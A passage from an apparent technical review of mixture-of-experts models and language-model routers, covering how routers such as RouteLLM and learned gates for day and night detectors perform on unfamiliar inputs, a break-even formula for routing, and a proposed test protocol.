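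FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is for organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of a public model, which keeps the experts compatible. The router initially represents each expert by the average embedding of its training data, a list of numbers that summarises the data's content. Developers can then combine the experts without training them together, and remove any expert whose owner withdraws permission. The combined model's average score over 31 tasks was 41% higher, in relative terms, than that of the public model alone. FlexOlmo divides training by dataset but routes individual tokens, so a single document can use several organisations' experts.

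These results don't show that specialists always beat a single model trained on all the data. Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, trained one detector on daytime driving scenes and another on night scenes. They then froze both and trained a gate to weight their outputs for each image. They compared this system with a fixed combination of the two detectors and with a single detector trained on all the images. The table gives the mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100, for one of the eight detector configurations they tried.

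| System | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Single detector trained on both | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| Day detector | 60.5 | 50.4 |
| Night detector | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Fixed combination | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| Learned gate | 60.8 | 55.0 |

The gate beat the fixed combination in all eight configurations, but beat the single detector on the full test set in only one. Even if the system had sent every image to the correct day or night specialist, it would have scored 60.5 and 54.8, below the single detector. The night detector did worse than the single one on night images in all eight configurations. Each specialist was trained on only half as many driving scenes, and daytime images presumably help a detector recognise cars and pedestrians at night.

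The gate learned to favour the matching detector even though its training didn't use the day and night labels. Training it on those labels gave slightly better results with four of five balancing settings, but the best gate was trained without them. The differences were all below 0.3 points, so for these images it hardly mattered whether the gate learned from the labels or from the detection task.

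### Routing requests among complete models

A router can also choose among complete models. The aim is often to save money by sending easy requests to a small model and difficult ones to a large model. For example, suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, and the large one costs ten times as much per question:

| Which models are right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 650 |
| Only the large model | 200 |
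| Only the small model | 50 |
| Neither | 100 |

The small model is right 70% of the time and the large one 85%. An oracle router would use the large model only for the 200 questions that the large model gets right and the small one gets wrong. It would be right 90% of the time and cost 28% as much as always using the large model. A router that sent a random half of the questions to each model would be right 77.5% of the time at 55% of the cost. Since random routing already beats the small model, a useful router has to beat random routing at the same cost.

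*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trains such a router on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The router predicts the probability that the large model's answer would be better, and uses the large model if that probability exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold saves more money but risks more bad answers. In some tests, the method more than halved costs without a noticeable loss of quality.

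More recent comparisons are less favourable to elaborate routers. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods on a common collection of models and datasets. The models had different strengths, as routing requires. But many methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All remained far below oracle routing, often because they failed to find the one model that could answer a question.

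The best-known deployed router came with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on signals such as when users switched models. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest paid plan, who would get the fast model by default and could select the reasoning model manually.

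All these routers predict which model will give the better answer, or a good enough one for less money. They may send legal and medical questions to different models if that improves the answers or saves money, but nothing in that goal leads them to separate similar questions from two different hospitals.

### Do sparse mixtures generalise better to new environments?

*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022) argues that models which route inputs to a few experts can generalise to new domains. Its model, GMoE, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. In some layers, a router sends each patch to a few experts. The idea is that different experts can learn to process different visual attributes, such as an animal's ears or fur, and still do so when the style of the picture changes. Park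 and Park note that GMoE starts from a pretrained model.

GMoE averaged about 68% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, compared with about 65.5% for an ordinary vision transformer of similar size trained with ERM. About half of the total gain came from Terra Incognita, the wildlife camera dataset, where accuracy rose from about 42% to 48.5%. On VLCS, accuracy rose by only about half a point.

The gain is larger than any that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found from a specialised training objective, and GMoE needs no environment labels. But the result has the same weaknesses as other DomainBed results, including test environments in which spurious features may still be useful and possible leakage from pretraining. The experts also gave GMoE more parameters than the ordinary transformer, so routing may not be the only reason for the gain.

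Pavlitska and colleagues tested their systems on images from dawn and dusk, which none of the detectors had seen in training on the driving data. This is a rough test of whether the advantage extends to experts that are complete models. The gated system beat the single detector in only two of eight configurations, which suggests that having experts is not enough to produce the advantage. This doesn't contradict the GMoE results, because GMoE's experts trained together and worked on patches.

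### When training can discover hidden groups

A typical mixture of experts is trained without group labels, so it is not obvious that its router will find the groups in the data. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* that gradient training can make the router find them in a setting where a single network fails.

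In their model, each input has d dimensions and belongs to one of several equally common clusters. The label in cluster c is

y = f_c(w_c·x) + s_c g(w_g·x) + noise.

Here f_c is a function specific to each cluster, while g is shared by all clusters. The vectors w_c and w_g are the input directions on which f_c and g depend. The coefficients s_c sum to zero, so the effect of g cancels out across clusters. For instance, a high value of g might raise the outcome in one cluster and lower it by the same amount in another.

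A single network trained on the pooled data receives almost no signal about the shared direction w_g at first, because the updates from different clusters cancel. It does receive a signal about the cluster directions w_c, so its neurons turn towards those. Kawata and colleagues measure how hard a function is to learn by its information exponent, k, the order of the first non-zero term when the function is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. Finding a direction takes about d^((k−2)/2) units of time, and the cancellation effectively raises the exponent for w_g by one. If d = 100 and k = 6, the network needs about 10,000 units for the cluster directions but at least 100,000 for the shared one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By then, the neurons have settled on the cluster directions. Kawata and colleagues prove that, in one version of the problem, the neurons never align with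 w_g noticeably better than a random vector would.

The mixture of experts avoids this in four phases:

1. The experts train with random starting weights. Each happens to start slightly closer to one cluster's direction, and training enlarges that advantage.
2. The router trains and learns to send each cluster to experts that have begun to learn it.
3. The experts start again from new random weights, but now each trains only on the inputs the router sends it. The effects of g no longer cancel, so the experts can learn both f_c and g.
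4. The final layer of each expert learns the exact shape of the functions.

The number of examples needed grows roughly as d^(k−1), the same rate as for learning a single function of this kind with an ordinary network. In a simulation with two clusters, 200 dimensions and eight experts, the mixture went through the expected stages. However, the simulated functions had an exponent of 3, and the proof that a single network fails requires an exponent of at least 5.

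The proof requires Gaussian inputs, enough experts that at least one specialises in each cluster, and cluster centres perpendicular to the directions that determine the label. It also relies on training the experts and router in separate phases, whereas developers usually train them together. The first phase must last long enough for the experts to differ, because otherwise the router has nothing to learn from.

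The clusters must also have different average inputs, or the router could not distinguish them. Zuo and Wang found the same limit for adaptive predictors.

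## What happens to routing when the inputs shift, and how is it tested?

A router is a learned predictor of which expert will do best on an input, so it too can rely on spurious features. Suppose a router sends each scan to one of two expert models, one for each hospital, and identifies the hospital by the typeface of the image's caption. If the first hospital's new software uses the second hospital's typeface, the router will send the first hospital's scans to the wrong model, even though neither the patients nor the models have changed.

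In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) found a shortcut of this kind in routers that choose between a large and a small language model. They collected requests that the small model could answer as well as the large one. A router built on BERT still sent every simple programming task and 98% of one-step arithmetic problems to the large model, while random routing sent about half. Two other routers trained on similar data did much the same. All three seem to have learned to send programming and maths to the large model regardless of difficulty. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent only 7% to 32% of the programming tasks to the larger model, but 64% to 70% of the arithmetic problems.

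Here the wrong routes only waste money. Routing by category would reduce accuracy if people started asking hard questions in a category that the router treats as easy.

### Two sources of error

If ℓᵢ(x) is the loss of expert i on input x, and r(x) is the expert the router picks, the average loss of the system is

E[minᵢ ℓᵢ(x)] + E[ℓ_r(x) − minᵢ ℓᵢ(x)],

where ℓ_r(x) is the loss of the chosen expert. The first term is the error under oracle routing, which no router can reduce. The second is the cost of wrong routes. A shift can increase either term, because the new inputs may be hard for every expert, or familiar inputs may start to look as if they belong to a different one.

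The split shows whether the router or the experts need improvement. With the day and night detectors described earlier, even perfect routing by time of day would have scored below a single detector, so improving the router would not have closed the gap, though improving the experts might have.

An oracle that picks the best expert for each input can look unrealistically good. If five models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 76% of the time, but no router could predict which. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, where the data contain one response per model and question. Collecting several responses per model to each question, or defining the oracle by environment instead of by input, removes much of the luck.

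### When routing beats a general model

Suppose there are two environments and an expert for each. Each expert is right 95% of the time in its own environment and 60% in the other, while one general model is right 88% of the time in both. If the router picks the right expert for a share q of the inputs, the system's accuracy is

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.60 + 0.35q.

This exceeds 0.88 only if q is above 0.80.

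| Correct routes | Accuracy | Error under oracle routing | Cost of wrong routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 90% | 91.5% | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 88.0% | 5 points | 7 points |
| 70% | 84.5% | 5 points | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 77.5% | 5 points | 17.5 points |

A shift that lowers the router's accuracy from 90% to 70% turns a gain of 3.5 points into a loss of 3.5 points, even if the experts perform as well as before.

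Routing matches the general model's accuracy when the router is right a fraction (g − b)/(a − b) of the time, where g is the general model's accuracy, a is an expert's accuracy on its own domain and b is its accuracy on other domains. If the general model improves to 93%, the router must be right 94% of the time to break even. If the general model stays the same but the experts score 80% outside their own domains, 53% is enough, because sending an input to the wrong expert reduces accuracy less.

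The average can also hide poor routing in one environment. If the environments are equally common, a router that is right for 99% of inputs from the first and 61% from the second is right for 80% overall. The system then scores 94.7% in the first environment and 81.4% in the second, where the general model would have scored much higher.

### A test protocol

A test of a routed system should separate the router's contribution from that of the experts:

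1. Compare learned routing with oracle routing, random routing, equal weights for all experts, and a general model that has the same training data and uses the same amount of computation.
2. Change parts of the input that should not matter. Count how often the route changes and how often the answer changes.
3. Hold out a whole environment, so that no expert has trained on it and neither the router nor its settings have been fitted to it.
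4. Report the results for each environment, including the worst, as well as the average.

The learned router's accuracy can be compared with that of random routing and oracle routing, which always picks the right expert. In the example, random routing scores 77.5% and oracle routing 95%, and a router that picks the right expert 90% of the time achieves 80% of the possible improvement over random routing. Comparing the router with a version that weights all experts equally shows whether the gain comes from choosing between experts or simply from having several.

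In the second step, a changed route may leave the answer unchanged, since two experts can give the same answer. If the answer does change, the tester can rerun the edited input through the original route. Suppose an edit changes the route in 200 of 1,000 pairs, and the answer in 50 of those 200. If the original route restores the answer in 40 of the 50, the change of route explains those 40. In the other ten, the original expert also changes its answer in response to the edit. Tests of routes need the same precautions against noise and faulty edits as tests of answers.

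### Detectors in unfamiliar light

Pavlitska and colleagues also tested their detectors on images whose time of day the dataset marks as "undefined". Like the dawn and dusk scenes, these images were absent from training. The table gives detection scores for the same configuration as before.

| System | Dawn and dusk | Undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Single detector trained on day and night | 60.1 | 78.8 |
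| Day detector | 58.9 | 76.3 |
| Night detector | 52.3 | 67.8 |
| Fixed combination | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| Learned gate | 59.4 | 74.4 |

At dawn and dusk, the gate usually gave more weight to the day detector, which was sensible. On the undefined images, its weights varied widely, and it did worse than the day detector alone. The fixed combination beat the gate on these images in all eight configurations, although the gate beat the fixed combination at dawn and dusk in six of the eight. Pavlitska and colleagues write that the gate matched or slightly exceeded the fixed combination on both sets, but this is inconsistent with their own figures for the undefined images.

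Small changes to the gate had large effects on the undefined images. Gates with one and four layers scored 58.71 and 58.74 on day and night images together, but 70.0 and 77.1 on the undefined images. A developer who compared them only on familiar images would have seen no reason to prefer either. Part of the 7.1-point difference may be noise, because the score is an average over types of object and some types may be rare in the undefined set. The undefined images are also an imperfect example of a new environment, since some may be ordinary day or night scenes without a label.

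The gate's advantage also depends on the baseline. Over all the images, the gate scored 58.95, compared with 56.69 when the two experts' outputs had equal weights and 58.69 when their detections were merged in a better way, still without a gate. The single detector did better than the gated system with half as many parameters, and took 82 milliseconds per image instead of 97.

### Language-model routers on unfamiliar tasks

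Torti and colleagues held out whole tasks from two collections of questions, RouterBench and SPROUT, which record how well each of 11 or 13 models answered and what the answer cost. RouterBench combines seven sources, such as school maths and general knowledge, and SPROUT combines six. The researchers trained routers on all sources but one, then tested them on the one left out. They scored each choice of model by

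reward − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much a dollar matters, and averaged the results over 13 values of λ.

The simplest router finds the 100 training questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. It measures similarity with text embeddings, which are designed to be close for texts with similar meanings. This worked about as well as more complicated methods on familiar sources, but on held-out sources it was no better than always using the model with the best average score in training.

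| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 nearest questions by text embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| The same, but only questions with the same answer format | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| 100 nearest questions by a language model's internal state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted average over sources, using the internal state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

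The failure resembles reliance on a spurious feature. When the training data includes a question's source, over 95% of the question's nearest neighbours come from that source, so they are good evidence of which model to use. When the source is missing, about 80% of the neighbours come from a single other source that is similar in topic or wording. Its results are rarely the best predictor of which models will do well.

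Torti and colleagues improved the router in two ways. First, they replaced the text embedding with the internal state of a language model that had read the question but not yet answered it. Nearly all the neighbours on RouterBench then had the same answer format (multiple choice or free text) as the new question, up from 76%. Restricting the original router to questions in the same format produced most of the gain on RouterBench but little of it on SPROUT. Second, they estimated how closely the new question resembled each training source and used those estimates as weights to average each model's results across the sources.

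Much of the benefit came from saving money. When λ was zero, so that only answer quality counted, no router beat the best single model on held-out tasks. On RouterBench, using the internal state only to predict costs raised the score from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while using it only to predict quality raised the score to 0.6754. On SPROUT, predicting quality mattered more than predicting costs.

Learned routers also scored lower than a fixed choice of model in other comparisons. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three tasks absent from their training. Two existing routers, RouterDC and GraphRouter, averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, while always using the largest model averaged 64.5%. The paper's own router averaged 66.1%, but the largest model had the best score on two of the three tasks.

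*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and, like *LLMRouterBench*, found many about equally accurate and far from the oracle. Its explanation is that routers mainly learn which models are good on average, and little about which model suits a particular question. With more training data, larger text encoders and further tuning, eight routers gained only 1.24 points on average. Some of the gap to the oracle may be luck that no router could exploit. However, a router that has learned only average quality would also fail when a new task changes how the models rank.

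Routing does not always degrade this much on new tasks. *Dr.LLM* (2025) trains routers that decide which layers of a single language model to run. On eight benchmarks outside their training data, accuracy fell by only 0.85 points on average. This is probably because every route passes through most of the same model, so a wrong choice reduces accuracy only slightly. In the break-even formula, this corresponds to a small difference between a and b.

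### Reworded requests

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a router sends a reworded question to the same model as the original. They had GPT-4o alter a sample of 420 questions by paraphrasing them, restructuring the grammar, replacing words with synonyms or adding typing errors. They describe consistency as uniformly low across commercial and academic routers, and suggest that several academic routers inherit BERT's sensitivity to surface wording.

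The edits were much harsher than ordinary rewording. GPT-4o was told to make "extremely strong and highly disruptive" changes and to add typing errors that left the meaning barely decipherable. A different model may therefore have been the right choice for some of the altered questions.

The number of available models also affects the consistency score. A router that picks evenly at random between two models will pick the same model again half of the time, while one that picks among 26 will do so about 4% of the time. RouteLLM, which had two models, ranked first of 11 for consistency, and Not Diamond, a commercial router with 26, ranked eighth. A router that always chose the same model would be perfectly consistent, and RouteLLM answered only 47% of the full set of questions correctly, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. A fairer version would subtract the agreement expected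 by chance.

Lu and colleagues did not report whether the answers changed along with the routes. When a system hides which model it chose, outside testers can check only the answers.

Changing the order of a prompt may reduce a router's accuracy more than changing a few words. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a router on one prompt and tested it on four others. Its accuracy stayed largely stable when the wording changed slightly but fell when the question came first. The paper also trained the router on one version of the OLMo-2 language model and tested it on others. The router transferred well among three fine-tuned versions, but not between those and the base model. Developers may therefore need to repeat their tests when they update a model, even if users' requests stay the same.

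### Changing the number of experts

Top-p routing, which runs more experts when the router's weights are spread more evenly, might help with unfamiliar or hard inputs. In *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) applied it to small add-on modules that fine-tune a frozen language model, and added up to two more experts if the chosen ones disagreed. They set the threshold so that an average of four experts were active, the same number as in a system that always used four.

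| Test inputs | Always four experts | Four on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| Shifted | 50.3% | 53.1% |

The adaptive method lost 0.6 points under the shift, compared with 2.5 for a fixed number of experts. Randomly varying the number of experts lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs to 52.1%, so variation alone does not explain the gain. However, the shifted inputs were harder or more ambiguous examples from the same subjects, so the experiment provides little evidence about new environments.

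The paper's data may also be unreliable. In its comparison of existing methods, DoRA scores exactly 0.6 points higher than LoRA in all 24 test results. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount every time, so the findings need independent replication.

Changing how many experts run can itself cause a shift inside the model. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Kim, Soro and Hwang, 2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which normally runs eight experts per layer for each token. When fewer experts run, the model rescales their weights wᵢ to add up to 1. If the experts' outputs are similar in size and only weakly correlated, the squared size of the combined output is roughly proportional to Σ wᵢ². This sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8 with eight equal weights and 1/4 with four.

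Halving the number of experts should therefore double the variance of the output. The measurements fit this well. In one middle layer, the variance was 0.0022 with eight experts, 0.0042 with four and 0.0083 with two. The larger output outweighs information from earlier layers, and the routers in later layers start to choose different experts.

To correct this, Kim and colleagues rescale each component of a layer's output to match the mean and spread it has when eight experts run. They estimate the means and spreads from about 8,000 tokens of ordinary web text, and the model needs no retraining. The table shows the average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and common sense.

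| Active experts | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.4% | not needed |
| 4 | 66.5% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 65.2% |

With four experts, the correction recovered 5.7 of the 8 lost points, so most of the loss came from the change in scale rather than the missing experts. The effect was larger on a set of competition maths problems, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 38.0% with four experts and rose to 64.6% after the correction. The inputs were the same throughout. Without such a correction, a test that varies the number of experts mixes the effect of having fewer experts with the effect of a distorted signal.

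### What to do when no expert fits

A system can fall back on a general model, average its experts' predictions or decline to answer. In the example with two environments, a router that gives reliable probabilities can apply the break-even rule to each input, using an expert only when the probability that it is the right one is above 80%. Suppose the likelier expert has a 95% probability of being right for 70% of inputs and a 60% probability for the rest. Always using the likelier expert gives 89.6% accuracy, while sending the 60% cases to the general model gives 91.7%.

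This rule fails if the input comes from a third environment, because the router may still confidently assign it to one of the two it knows. Suppose the router assigns 95% of familiar inputs correctly, and in the third environment the experts are right 60% of the time and the general model 80%. Routing is about 5 points more accurate than the general model on familiar inputs and 20 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones, so the general model is better overall if more than about 21% of inputs are unfamiliar. A separate test for unfamiliar inputs would let the system send those to the general model and route the rest to the experts.

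Averaging requires no extra model, but it has to run every expert. With two experts it may not help much, because if both are right 60% of the time and equally confident, their disagreements are settled by chance and accuracy stays at 60%. Averaging helps when the expert that is right tends to be more confident, or when there are more experts with different weaknesses. Three experts that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, reach 65% by majority vote.

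The detector results slightly favour the general model. At dawn and dusk, the single detector beat the fixed combination in seven of eight configurations. On the undefined images, each won in four. The combination took about twice as long per image in the configuration shown in the table. For language models, the strongest general model is also hard to beat on unfamiliar tasks, though it may be expensive.

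Declining to answer makes sense if someone else can handle the case and a mistake would be serious. If a wrong answer is six times as bad as a referral to a doctor, the system should decline whenever its chance of error exceeds one in six, or about 17%. The general model in the example should then answer in the two familiar environments, where it is wrong 12% of the time, but decline in the third, where it is wrong 20% of the time.

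The system needs a score that separates its likely mistakes from its correct answers in order to decline only the risky cases within an environment. Saliencro and colleagues tested a score based on the spread of the router's weights and the disagreement between experts. On the shifted inputs, declining to answer the least certain fifth of questions raised accuracy on the rest from 53.1% to only 53.5%.
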